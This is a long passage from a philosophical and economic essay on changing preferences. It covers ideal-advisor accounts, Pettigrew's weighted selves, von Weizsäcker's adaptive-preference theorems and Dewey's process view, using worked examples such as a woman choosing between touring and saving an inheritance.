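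The philosopher Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. In her example, a person chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each life cultivates or destroys the sensitivities needed to appreciate the other. As Norlin (1995) puts it in a review of her paper, an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be such a chameleon that it would have no personality left with which to prefer one.

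Rosati also doubted that people would care what their advisers wanted. Someone who lacks empathy may be unmoved to hear that an empathetic version of herself would want her to be kinder, just as a person who hates chocolate gets no reason to order chocolate pie from the preferences of an imaginary self who loves it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers part of this objection by counting a person's ideals among her motives. If she already wishes she were kinder, the adviser's preference connects with something she cares about, but this answer doesn't apply to someone who has no such wish.

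Norlin thinks Rosati showed only that the ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also suggests an easier standard, in which the adviser knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. That makes the adviser more believable but less able to settle what the person wants. At 50, the woman with the inheritance knows a great deal about having toured and little about the life in which she saved, and she may never be able to know both equally well.

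Sobel's and Rosati's objections are most damaging to the hope of a complete ranking of lives. A person can see that ten healthy years are better than ten years of untreated toothache without living through both. Lives that teach a person to value different things are harder to compare, and the choice between touring and saving at 25 is a choice between such lives.

### Choosing how to idealise

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who bases a person's good on her wants should idealise those wants at all. In his analogy, which Sobel recounts, we check the batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to correct. Philosophers who believe in facts about value that are independent of our wants can treat reflection as a way to detect those facts, but most defenders of full-information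 accounts want to do without them.

Sobel replies, in defence of idealising, that information shows a person what her options are really like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would clean her palate between samples, make sure she was equally hungry each time and vary the order of the flavours. He would do this so that she reacts to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used earlier. He needn't believe that there is a correct favourite independent of her tastes.

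This seems right about information. But an ideal reflector also has to weigh conflicting considerations, and there are many ways to do that. Procedures can differ over whether to keep a general principle or a strong feeling about a particular case when the two conflict, and over whether to consult people when they are calm or when they are moved.

Suppose a year of silence in a monastery would make the 25-year-old indifferent to both money and music, without giving her any false information. One procedure for ideal reflection includes that year because it is an experience she lacks, while another excludes it because it would change her without informing her. The facts don't settle which procedure is better, so choosing one requires the kind of value judgement that the procedure was supposed to provide.

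If she picks the procedure using her present attitudes, her attitudes about how to reflect don't get corrected like all her others, though she may be just as wrong about them. If she asks which procedure her ideal self would pick, she first needs a procedure to identify her ideal self. It also isn't enough for a procedure to produce someone who approves of it. The woman who comes out of the monastery may be delighted that she went, but successful brainwashing also leaves people pleased with the result.

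Arbital's answer is to build in the standards we would use to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change our minds, such as a pattern of spinning pixels that hacks the brain. This excludes crude manipulation but doesn't help with the monastery case, where people who agree about all the facts could still disagree over whether she was persuaded or altered.

The other answer is that the choice of starting procedure may not matter, because every sensible one might lead to much the same result. Yudkowsky thought this was possible, though he accepted that different procedures might instead lead to different end points, each good by its own standards.

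Smith once argued that ideal reasoners would agree, but he has since given up that argument. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024), he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each adjusts his principles and judgements until they fit together, then considers the other's starting points and rejects them on what he regards as good grounds. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon comes to believe in duties that limit what we may do for the greater good. To decide which of them has reasoned badly, we would need to know which starting points deserve belief, and Smith found no way to determine this without assuming in advance what is desirable. He now tries to derive moral obligations from what it is to be an agent rather than from anyone's moral convictions.

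Smith's concession leaves agreement among ideal reasoners as only a hope, though it doesn't prove that they would disagree. We have less reason to accept a theory that assumes where reflection leads than one that establishes it.

### Two books in two orders

Even when one person follows one procedure, the result may depend on what comes first. Suppose the 25-year-old is about to read two persuasive books. In one, a memoir, a musician argues for spending everything on touring and says that people who praise security are making excuses for their fear. In the other, the daughter of a penniless singer argues for saving everything and says that people who praise the artist's life are making excuses for their vanity.

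She starts by wanting to spend 50% of the inheritance on touring. Whichever book she reads first moves her halfway towards its recommendation. It also makes her suspicious of the other book, which then moves her only a tenth of the way towards its own.

| Order | At the start | After the first book | After the second book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoir, then daughter's book | 50% | 75% | 67.5% |
| Daughter's book, then memoir | 50% | 25% | 32.5% |

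In both cases she has read the same two books and has the same facts, yet she ends up wanting to spend about two-thirds of the money on touring in one case and about a third in the other. Each version of her can also dismiss the other as frightened or vain.

The order of the books would not matter if they were only evidence about a question of fact. Suppose she gives even odds that touring would make her happy. If the memoir triples those odds and the daughter's book halves them, she ends with odds of 3 to 2, or 60%, in either order, because 3 × ½ equals ½ × 3. Order matters in the table because the first book changes how she judges the second. A defender of ideal reflection can call this a fault and say that a sound reasoner would give the second book a fair hearing. But deciding how much suspicion is fair requires a view on whether the musician or the daughter is right about people's motives,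 and there may be no neutral answer when those motives are mixed.

The defender could also try both orders, as in the ice-cream test. But the two results average 50%, which is where she began and which neither reader accepts. Varying the order works for ice cream because the palate recovers between samples. The defender could instead imagine two copies of her, one for each order, who meet afterwards and argue. Their views might well move closer, since each would learn how much her view owed to chance, but they might also end up still disagreeing, as Singer and Scanlon did.

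Yudkowsky's procedure would record the difference as spread and leave the decision open. That is sensible, but it means that her volition does not yet contain an answer. The example proves only that order can matter. Experiments would be needed to find out how often it does among real people.

### If only some wants converge

The two readers still agree about a lot. For example, both rank handing the money to a swindler below touring and saving. We can say that one option is better for her than another only if every version of her that reflected well would rank it higher. The resulting ranking is transitive but incomplete, with touring and saving both above the swindler and neither above the other. No single utility function can represent this ranking, but a set of functions can, with one for each version of her.

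Such a partial ranking could be very useful. It would probably rank torture, hunger and fraud as bad, and it would have practical use under Yudkowsky's rule that preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. An adviser who knew only this ranking could protect her from most of the ways to ruin her life, but couldn't answer her question about whether to go on tour.

A compromise doesn't settle what to recommend either. Suppose she could tour for five years and save half the money. The reader who began with the memoir gives touring 10, the compromise 7 and saving 3, while the other reader gives saving 10, the compromise 7 and touring 3. The compromise has the highest total, with 14 against 13 for each of the others. But the units on each reader's scale are arbitrary, and if we double the first reader's numbers, touring beats the compromise by 23 to 21. To recommend an option,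 the adviser needs a way to compare the two scales, and more information won't provide one because both readers are already fully informed.

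## The view that a person is many selves whose preferences must be weighed

The two readers who disagree about touring are imaginary versions of one woman, but her selves at 25 and 50 are real, or will be, and what she does with the inheritance affects both. On the many-selves view, both can be right about what they want, and a good decision gives some weight to each. Someone who holds this view can accept that basic preferences change and still hope to reach one ranking of the options.

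### A weighted average

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2018) proposed a formula for weighing the preferences of a person's different selves. He had spent more than a decade unable to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends more than time looking after a child, but he had watched other people reverse that order once they became parents, and he thought he might do the same.

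One of his examples is Aneri, who has two job offers. She can train as a police officer (P) or become a conservation officer for her local council (C). She now values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so she would find the police job frustrating because it has very little room for self-direction. But people's values often shift to suit their work, and after some years in the police she would probably value conformity more and like the job a lot. Suppose she now gives P a score of 4 and C a score of 6. Her future self in the police would give P a 10, and her future self in conservation would give C a 7.

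If *w* is the weight on her present self and 1 − *w* is the weight on her later self, the jobs are worth:

P: 4w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 6w

C: 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w

C wins only if 7 − *w* is greater than 10 − 6*w*, which means *w* must be more than 0.6. If she counts both selves equally, P wins 7 to 6.5, and she should take the job that appeals to her less today. Ordinary decision theory, in which she consults only her present values, is the special case where *w* is 1.

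The full formula also covers past selves and uncertainty about the future:

V(a) = Σ p(s) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

Here *a* is an option, and each state *s* is a complete account of what might happen if she chooses it, including how her values would develop. She assigns that account probability *p(s)*, the functions *U₁* to *Uₙ* belong to her successive selves, and the weights *α* add up to 1.

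Pettigrew averages only the selves' utilities. For the probabilities, Aneri uses her present beliefs. All her selves want their beliefs to be true, so none of them has a complaint if she has made good use of what she knows about the others' beliefs. But a later self who wants something different has a complaint if Aneri ignores her.

### What could fix the weights

Rationality does little to fix *w*. Burri (2022) points out in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that the theory's only rational constraint is that the weights add up to one, so Aneri can find weights that justify taking either job. Pettigrew accepts this but thinks that some weights are more reasonable than others, and he gets much of his guidance from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

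In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions later carried out, and lasting desires and character traits. These connections come in degrees. A woman of 50 has far more of them with herself at 49 than with herself at 25. Parfit thought that a weaker connection could justify weaker concern, so her attitude to a distant self might reasonably resemble her attitude to another person. He described a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may make him suffer in fifty years. In Parfit's view, the boy may not be irrational, but he may be acting wrongly, as he would be if he endangered someone else's health.

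Another of Parfit's cases concerns loyalty to an earlier self. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit land. He signs a document that will give it to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to when he is older. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should not regard the man who begs as the man she made the promise to.

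Pettigrew uses this kind of closeness to set the weights, giving more weight to selves whose outlook is more like the present self's. This matters for Aneri because the conservation job would change her less. Suppose she gives the later conservation officer a weight of 0.5 but the later police officer only 0.3, with the rest going to her present self. Then C is worth 6.5 and P is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8, so C ranks higher. Weights based on closeness favour options that leave a person as she is. That protects her from giving up her values just because others would be easier to satisfy, but it also counts against any change she would have been right to make.

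Burri develops this second point. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but expects that once he retires he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew advises him to commit the money, since Fernando is closer to his present self than to his retired self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and expects to prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit her money to portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better. The formula can accommodate that judgement and nearly any other, so it gives limited help to someone who doesn't already know the right weights.

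Past selves get some weight too, at least when the present self benefits fairly from their sacrifices. If the woman with the inheritance had saved it at 25, against her own inclinations, she might at 50 owe something to the young musician she had been, who went without. Perhaps she could take a year off to tour.

Another problem is that weights based on closeness change as she ages. Suppose that at 25 she gives touring a 10 and saving a 3, and at 50 she gives touring a 2 and saving an 8. At each age she puts a weight of 0.7 on her current self and 0.3 on the other. Touring then wins at 25, by 7.6 to 4.5, and saving wins at 50, by 6.5 to 4.4, so the same formula gives her different rankings at different ages. If she fixed both weights at one half, touring would win by 6 to 5.5 at either age, but at 25 she would have to give her 50-year-old self's preferences as much weight as her own, despite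 having little in common with her. Pettigrew prefers to let the weights change. He argues that a person isn't irrational merely because others could exploit her changes of mind.

### Putting different selves on one scale

Aneri's calculation also depends on a common scale, which the two readers lacked. Her later self in the police could write her 10 as a 5 and still want the same things. P would then be worth 4w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − w, and C would win at every weight. It also matters where each scale puts its zero. If both jobs led to the same later self, adding 3 to all of that self's scores would raise both sums equally. But the police self appears in only one of the sums, so adding 3 to her scores raises only the total for the police job.

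Pettigrew thinks a common scale would measure something real, because utilities represent how strongly a person wants things. That strength shows in how disappointed she is when she doesn't get them and in the risks she takes to get them. The economist John Harsanyi gave the example of a man who risks his life to escape a regime that has barred him from university. The risk is good evidence of how much the man wants an education compared with other things he wants, but weaker evidence of how strong his wants are compared with those of another person, who may want everything more intensely, including life.

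Harsanyi's own method was to have one person imagine being each of the others. Aneri would ask whether she would rather be her present self in one situation or her later self in another, and assign numbers that match her answers. Pettigrew doubts people can do this in the cases that trouble them most. He is not confident he could say whether it is worse to be his present self and lose his job, or to be the parent he might become and see his child lose theirs.

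A cruder method scores everyone's worst outcome as 0 and everyone's best as 1. Pettigrew's counterexample is Michael, who has a vivid, dark imagination and is always thinking up more terrible tortures. Suppose losing his job was halfway between his worst and best outcomes, at 0.5. He then imagines something twice as far below the best as his old worst outcome. The score for losing his job rises to 0.75, so the method treats the loss as half as serious as before, although he dreads it as much as ever. The method would make the same mistake with a woman who had learned by 50 how badly a life can go.

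Pettigrew concludes that none of the standard methods works between selves, but that a closely related method, matching intervals on the two scales, does. This is plausible for some intervals. The difference between having a migraine and not having one probably matters about as much to Aneri in the police as it does to her today. But somebody has to judge that the intervals match, and Aneri needs a common zero as well as a common unit.

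### Choosing a self one has never been

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised the more basic problem that Aneri may have no idea what scores to use. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argued that some experiences teach a person what she could not have learned in any other way, and also change what she cares about. Her most famous example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it and that no human could understand what it is like. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. A woman who has never been a parent cannot know how much she would value it, and by the time she does know, her values may have changed. She therefore has no utility to enter in the formula.

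Pettigrew replies that Aneri can treat uncertainty about her future values like any other uncertainty. Each set of values she might come to have belongs to a different possible state, and she can give each state a probability. Suppose she learns that seven in ten recruits like her come to love police work and score it at 10, while the other three never change and keep scoring it at 4. Her expected later score for P is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, so C wins if *w* is more than 0.375, down from 0.6 before. If only half of the recruits come to love the work, the expected score is 7, and C wins as long as she gives her present self any weight.

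Paul finds this inauthentic, because Aneri would be settling a deeply personal question with statistics about strangers. Paul suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become in it. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects on Paul's behalf that the statistics don't give Aneri knowledge of her own future values, and that people should act on what they know.

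Pettigrew rejects both replies, and he seems right that people can choose sensibly despite their ignorance. Patients agree to operations based on what happened to other patients, and few of us think they are inauthentic for doing so. But Aneri can learn from a survey only how many officers love the job, not how much that love would count on the scale she uses now. If Paul is right, she can't find that out by imagining it either. Paul's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the common scale than to the forecasts.

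### Comparing lives by the steps between them

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If the policy also changes those preferences, the standard for judging it depends on the policy itself. The economist von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, argued that preferences are still a useful standard if we know how they change. His method doesn't require weights or a common scale.

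Let *x* and *y* be two ways of living, which in his model are baskets of goods. If a person has *x* for long enough, her preferences settle down, and he calls the result the preferences induced by *x*. She has status-quo-favouring preferences if two conditions hold for every *x* and *y*:

- If she prefers *y* to *x* with the preferences induced by *x*, she also prefers *y* to *x* with the preferences induced by *y*.
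- If she finds *y* at least as good as *x* with the preferences induced by *x*, she also does so with the preferences induced by *y*.

For example, a woman who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris once she has moved there and got used to it. The definition also allows her to prefer Berlin while she lives in Berlin and Paris while she lives in Paris. It excludes the person who would always rather be in the other city. Someone whose preferences never change satisfies it automatically.

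Von Weizsäcker calls these preferences "adaptive", a word other writers use for sour-grapes preferences. The fox in the fable thinks less of the grapes because he can't reach them, whereas the woman in Paris thinks more of the city because she lives there.

An improvement sequence is a finite series of ways of living, *x₀*, *x₁*, …, *x_T*, in which the person prefers each one to the one before it, according to the preferences that the earlier one induced. A single self compares the two options at each step, so nobody has to compare different selves' scores.

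Aneri might refuse to move directly from conservation to the police and, once in the police, refuse to move directly back. But she might gladly become a park ranger and, once used to that, a ranger who can issue fines, then an investigator of wildlife crime, and finally a police officer. If a series of moves she would accept leads to the police job and none leads back to conservation, the police job ranks higher in one sense.

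The ranking is relevant to her welfare only if people want to follow improvement sequences. Von Weizsäcker assumes that they do, and calls this assumption the Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, people prefer following an improvement sequence to staying at its starting point, even though they know it will change their preferences, provided they expect not to go round in a circle.

### The two theorems

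Theorem 1 rules out circles. If a person has status-quo-favouring preferences, no improvement sequence brings her back to where she started. The theorem requires three further assumptions:

- Continuity: if she prefers *y* to *x*, small enough changes to the baskets or to her preferences don't reverse this.
- Non-satiation: she prefers a basket with more of every good.
- Regularity: an indifference curve joins baskets that she finds equally good. With two goods, if curves from two different sets of preferences pass through the same basket, either they are the same curve or they meet only there.

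When there are more than two goods, von Weizsäcker also assumes that if a person can improve from *x* to *y* and then from *y* to *z*, she can get from *x* to *z* through some mixture of *x* and *z*.

These extra assumptions are not just technical. Suppose there are only three options, with nothing in between:

| What she has | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

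Each row is a consistent ranking, and her preferences favour the status quo. She prefers B to A both when she has A and when she has B, and the same is true of C over B and of A over C. Yet she would move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and welcome every move. The theorem excludes this case because it deals with goods that people can have in any amount. Jobs, children and home towns tend to come only in whole units, so the result is less certain to apply to the choices where people's values change most.

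Anyone willing to compare utilities across selves can use a much shorter proof. It assumes that a person gets the most out of any basket once she is used to it. When she moves from *x* to *y*, her utility rises as judged by her old preferences. As she gets used to *y*, it rises again or stays the same. Her utility is therefore higher after every move, so she can never return to where she began. Von Weizsäcker's longer proof reaches the same conclusion without assuming that such comparisons make sense.

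Theorem 2 goes in the other direction. Besides continuity and non-satiation, it assumes that no improvement sequence is circular and that, if prices and her budget stay the same, her purchases eventually settle on the same basket whatever her tastes were at the start. There is then a function *V*, which never changes, such that

V(y) > V(x) if and only if an improvement sequence leads from x to y.

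This also means that her preferences favour the status quo. In the long run she buys what she would have bought by maximising *V* all along, but *V* isn't the utility function of any of her selves. With the preferences that A induces, she may turn down B even though *V*(B) is higher than *V*(A). *V* represents where a series of welcome steps could take her.

Von Weizsäcker published a version of the theory for two goods in 1971. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he recalls that nobody followed it up because many theorists thought it would not extend to more goods. He has since extended it, and he restated the whole theory in *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024). The proofs are simplest in a model where preferences lag one period behind consumption. To prove Theorem 1 in continuous time, he needs an additional assumption about how smoothly preferences adapt.

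### People who stick and people who switch

*V* cannot exist for a man who prefers B when he has A and A when he has B. He would gladly go from A to B, so *V*(B) would have to be greater than *V*(A), but he would also gladly go back, so *V*(A) would have to be greater than *V*(B). A woman who prefers whichever of the two she already has creates no such contradiction, because she would refuse to move in either direction. A longer route through other options might still put B above A for her.

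In his lecture *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour* (2012), von Weizsäcker described a man who values his piano at €500 while he owns it and at €700 once it is gone. He sells it for €500, buys it back for €700 and then accepts a gift of €200. He considers each step an improvement, yet he ends up with the same piano and the same money he started with. Without the gift he would have lost €200, much as the stamp collector lost money on her swaps. Von Weizsäcker argues that, because of such losses, evolution would have favoured people who stick with what they have. That is plausible for pianos, but paying to switch back and forth is sometimes worth it, as with winter tyres.

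It is hard to tell which kind of person the woman with the inheritance is. After touring, she would rather have saved. If she would also have been glad to have saved, had she done so, *V* ranks saving above touring. If she would have spent her fifties wishing she had toured, she is like the man with the piano, and no *V* exists for her. She lived only one of the two lives, so we can't check. She may also have changed simply because she got older. The theorems don't cover that case because, as von Weizsäcker notes, preferences in his model depend on past consumption, and age has no effect of its own.

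### Getting stuck

Theorem 2 assumed that a person's purchases end up in the same place whatever her initial tastes. Von Weizsäcker admits that this may be false. With the same income and prices, she might settle on A or B depending on the tastes she begins with. He says he can still derive a *V* for two goods, and B may be higher on it. But the early steps of every improving route from A to B may cost more than she can afford. She could borrow the money and repay it at the end if she knew the route existed. More likely, she tries a few small changes, dislikes them and concludes that A is best.

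This path dependence makes *V* much harder to use. An observer can't work out what ranks highest for her by watching where she settles, because she would have settled elsewhere with a different history. Von Weizsäcker gives the example of health care, which Britain, Germany and Switzerland pay for in different ways. He thinks voters in each country strongly prefer their own system. He conjectures that the three systems have different values of *V*, so that two of the countries could improve by changing. He may be right, but he doesn't identify the two countries, and a poll wouldn't identify them either, because voters in each country would choose their own system.

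### Whether the last step is the best

The economist Christoph Vanberg (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, accepts that people often come to value what they are used to. His main doubts are about the Improvement Axiom. It fits someone who learns to play the piano and comes to love it, but it fits drinking and smoking badly. A woman who never drinks may like the idea of a glass of wine with dinner. Once she is used to one glass she prefers two, and once used to two she prefers three, a sequence few people would choose in advance. Her preferences favour the status quo and she welcomes each step, so *V* ranks heavy drinking above sobriety. If Theorem 1 applies to her, no series of welcome steps leads back, and her recovery would be a decline by this measure.

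Excluding addictions from the theory would require an independent standard for telling good changes of preference from bad ones, and von Weizsäcker wanted to keep such judgements to a minimum. Vanberg also notices a gap in the reasoning. The axiom concerns preferences between whole sequences, whereas *V* ranks single baskets. A traveller can be glad she went on a journey without thinking its destination is better than home.

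Vanberg's last objection concerns freedom. If *V* is the true measure of what is good for Aneri, and it ranks the police job higher, she makes a mistake by turning that job down. A government that knew *V* could then justify pushing her into it for her own good. Von Weizsäcker is unlikely to welcome this, since he holds that in a free society a person's choice is legitimate simply because it is hers. Vanberg replies that anyone who believes this can let Aneri choose at every stage and doesn't need a single ranking, whether or not her preferences favour the status quo.

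## The view that preferences are formed by living and choosing

Pettigrew and von Weizsäcker assume that Aneri has a definite preference at every moment, even if it later changes. Defenders of the process view doubt this. They think there may be no fact yet about which job she prefers when she first compares police work with conservation, and that she forms a preference partly by taking one of the jobs, doing it and judging how it went.

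The American philosopher John Dewey described how this might work in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). He distinguished prizing a thing from appraising it, or asking whether it is worth wanting. A child who jumps up and down at the sight of ice cream is prizing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he thought people need to appraise things only when habit or impulse gets them into trouble. Someone who can't digest milk eats ice cream happily until she connects it with her stomach aches. Then she has to decide whether to give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind, and she may end up liking something different.

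### An aim that changes along the way

Suppose a man comes home from work every evening tired and irritable. At first he only feels that something is wrong. Dewey thought that identifying the problem is part of solving it. The man decides that the problem is his commute, which takes forty minutes on a crowded train. He now has a provisional aim, a shorter journey, which Dewey called an "end-in-view".

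A man who wants a shorter commute looks at flats near his office. They cost €500 a month more than his own, and he finds he doesn't want a short journey that badly. He tries cycling instead, expecting the ride to take about half an hour, but it takes fifty-five minutes. By his original standard the bicycle has failed, but after a month he is getting home in a good mood and has begun to take a longer route along the river.

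He then revises his aim from a shorter journey to an hour outdoors by himself every day, so when somebody offers him a similar job five minutes from home, he turns it down. The new aim is provisional too. If he has a child, an hour alone may start to look selfish, and he will have to think again.

Dewey would look for the change in what the man does. He held that the value someone puts on an end shows in "the care he devotes to obtaining and using the means" (quoted in McDonald, *Dewey's Theory of Values*). The man now gets up earlier and mends his own punctures, which he would not have done to shorten his journey.

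The encyclopedia illustrates Dewey's account with a walker who is heading for a lake and comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, she has poor balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the other side. The lake now seems less attractive. Dewey concluded that it is irrational to fix the value of an end before finding out what achieving it requires and leads to. Stigler and Becker could accept all of this, since they would say that the walker likes the lake as much as ever but it has become harder to reach. The cyclist is a better example for Dewey because his standard of success has changed, as well as the difficulty of meeting it.

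On Dewey's account, a judgement that something is worth wanting is a prediction, roughly "try it, you'll like it". Argument can make the prediction plausible, but people have to test it by acting on it. They also never learn how the options they didn't choose would have turned out. The woman with the inheritance, for example, can't find out what her life would have been like if she had saved the money.

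This brings Dewey close to the ideal-reflection view, and he described the good as what we would approve of wanting in calm, informed reflection. But he denied that reflection ever reaches a final answer. Circumstances keep changing and people keep imagining new ways to live, so nobody ever has complete information. He also thought that learning is part of what makes a life good, so wanting to skip to the final answer is like wanting to skip life. Railton could reply that a fully informed adviser might well want the woman to learn things for herself. Dewey's point about incomplete information is harder for him to answer, because an adviser can't be fully informed about possibilities that nobody has thought of yet.

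### Wanting better wants

Knight criticized the assumption of fixed wants well before Stigler and Becker defended it. In *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, Knight (1922) pointed out that a science needs a stable subject matter, and that economists had assumed human wants are stable. Critics such as Thorstein Veblen had already objected that advertisers change what people want, and they mostly regretted this. Knight went further and held that wants grow by their nature. In his view, an ordinary person chiefly wants "more, and better wants", and what she pursues now serves as much to create a new want as to satisfy the old one.

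Knight presented this as a plain fact about how people think, based on everyday observation. He wrote that the man in the street believes tastes can be disputed and that people with the wrong ones deserve contempt, and that it takes an education to argue oneself out of this view. Knight also observed that people will starve or freeze before they adopt another group's food and dress, so even hunger is a want for food of a particular kind.

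Knight surely overstated the point, since someone ordering lunch mostly wants to eat. But some people do want to acquire a desire they don't yet have. University of Richmond's *Knight on Authority and Leadership* (2020) applies Knight's idea to a person who decided that it would be good to share the family's interest in running and only then, slowly, began to run. The person had no sign of a taste for running when making the decision, although one can still say that the taste was hidden and came out later.

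James Buchanan, an economist who studied under Knight and won the Nobel Prize in 1986, developed the idea in his essay "Natural and Artifactual Man". He argued that a human being is partly an animal with predictable appetites and partly an artifact of his own making. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) gives examples of people who want to lose weight, finish college or become better spouses. Each wants to become a somewhat different person but can't fully know what being that person will be like.

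Stigler and Becker would call a college course an investment in skill. Buchanan, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Buchanan on Becoming* (2011), thought the metaphor of capital investment "seems misplaced" for spending on knowledge. An investor who buys a machine already knows what she wants it to make, but a student may not know what she wants from a philosophy course, and taking it may affect what she wants.

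Buchanan also borrowed from Knight an account of how people change themselves. Knight wrote that a man acquires his character "chiefly by posing as better than he is", until part of the pretence becomes a habit. Cato Institute's *What Should Economists Do* repeats the remark. For example, a smoker who has told her friends that she has quit may refuse cigarettes at parties to keep up appearances, and a year later she may go without them out of habit, even when she is alone.

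Buchanan used this idea to defend freedom. Economists usually defend freedom as a way for people to get what they want, but Buchanan wrote that "Man wants liberty to become the man he wants to become", and that people want it because they don't yet know who that will be.

Rizzo (2013), in *James M. Buchanan*, uses the essay to criticise the textbook account of choice, in which a consumer has already ranked everything she could have, at every date and in every circumstance. She only has to look up the best option she can afford, so she could in principle make all her decisions at once. Rizzo thinks people take time to decide because they are still working out what they want, and that they finish working it out only when they choose.

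If choosing forms preferences, the claim that "people choose what they prefer" may be empty, because whatever someone chooses counts as what she preferred. Rizzo answers that the claim describes a process in which a person learns and changes as she moves from indecision to decision. This gives the claim a meaning, but testing it would require evidence of the process besides the final choice. We have some in the cyclist's case, because he would have described his aim differently before his first ride and after a month. Rizzo also concedes that for familiar, repeated choices, assuming the preference existed beforehand may be harmless.

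### Weighing reasons and filling in vague aims

Dewey discussed a man buying a suit. Suppose he usually cares most about durability and price, so he gives each a weight of 0.4 and style 0.2. But he will wear this suit to interviews for a much better job. As he looks at what the shop has, he changes the weights to 0.1 for durability, 0.2 for price and 0.7 for style.

| | Durability | Cheapness | Style | Total, usual weights | Total, new weights |
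|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain suit | 8 | 9 | 3 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Stylish suit | 4 | 3 | 9 | 4.6 | 7.3 |

A fixed-taste theorist has a good explanation for this. The man always wanted a better job, style is a means of getting it, and the new weights follow from an old want and some new facts. But it doesn't cover everything he has to decide. The encyclopedia adds that he may expect to care more about style once he is richer, and may therefore buy a suit that he will still like then. He has probably never thought about how much weight to give his future tastes, and if so, he has to decide that in the shop.

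The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that the reasons for and against an option often have no exact weights until someone decides, and that deciding gives them their weights. On this view, the pleasures of touring and the value of security are both real reasons for the woman with the inheritance at 25, but nothing yet makes one outweigh the other.

Nozick compared the decision to a legal precedent. A court's ruling guides later cases, though a later court can overturn it. If the woman chooses to tour, and two years later has to choose between another tour and a well-paid job, she has already given music more weight than money. She can reverse that, but she now needs a reason to, which she didn't need the first time and wouldn't need if her first choice had been a whim.

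Sometimes the aim itself is too vague to weigh. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson described how people deliberate by making their ends more specific. The woman may want "a life in music". If she takes this to mean earning a living on stage, saving the money works against it. If she takes it to mean playing regularly with people she admires, a teaching job and a weekend band would be enough. In Richardson's account, a life that meets the specific version must also meet the vague one, so she has made her aim more specific without abandoning it.

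The vague aim didn't determine the answer, since both versions fit it. But she can't specify it in any way she likes. Richardson's test is whether the specific aim fits with the rest of what she cares about. Deciding that owning a guitar counts as a life in music would fail this test, because it fits badly with her admiration for working musicians and the hours she has spent practising. Both of the serious versions may pass.

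### Values a person does not yet grasp

Richardson's deliberator starts with an aim she roughly understands. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard studies people who are trying to acquire a value they barely understand yet. Her main example is a student in a music appreciation class who wants to love classical music for its own sake. The music still bores her, so she keeps herself going with lesser motives, such as pleasing the teacher.

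A student learning to appreciate classical music cannot yet honestly say that she listens to a symphony because it is beautiful. She could say that she listens to please her teacher, but that leaves out her hope of one day not needing such a motive. Callard called reasons like hers "proleptic", or anticipatory. The student acts on a reason that she herself regards as a poor version of the one she will have if she succeeds.

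Stigler and Becker's account of music fits a student who already has a clear taste for music appreciation and lacks only the skill. Callard's student thinks her taste itself is defective and wants her later self to correct it. The two accounts may predict the same hours of listening, but they differ over whether the student's present preferences are a good guide to what she is trying to do, and Callard's student would say they aren't.

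The philosopher Ruth Chang worked on choices in which a person understands both options well. Someone who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea may find neither better than the other. The two need not be equal, because a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would then have to be better than the coffee, and she may find that it isn't. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), Chang concluded that two things can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal.

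The woman with the inheritance could reason the same way. If touring and saving were exactly equal, an extra $100 for touring should decide it, but it doesn't. The argument is weaker here than for the drinks, because $100 also wouldn't decide it for someone who doesn't know which life is better for her, whereas someone choosing between the coffee and the tea has very little left to find out.

In later work, Chang argued that when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one of them and thereby give herself a reason she didn't have before. Two people might each have made a good partner for her, but once she commits to one, his needs count for her in a way that the other's don't. Similarly, if a woman commits herself to touring, she has a reason to continue because it is now her project.

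### What the view leaves in place

Defenders of the process view hold that a person has no complete ranking of her options in advance, so even a very clever observer could not discover one. They can still accept that some function over whole histories would fit whatever she ends up doing.

They can also accept that she has many settled preferences. She would rather be well than ill, both at 25 and at 50. Dewey thought that people form general ends such as health from long experience of what illness does to them, and that these ends are reliable without being absolute. She also doesn't need a complete ranking to get on with her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on preferences that a person choosing one of five objects needn't rank the other four if she knows which she likes best.

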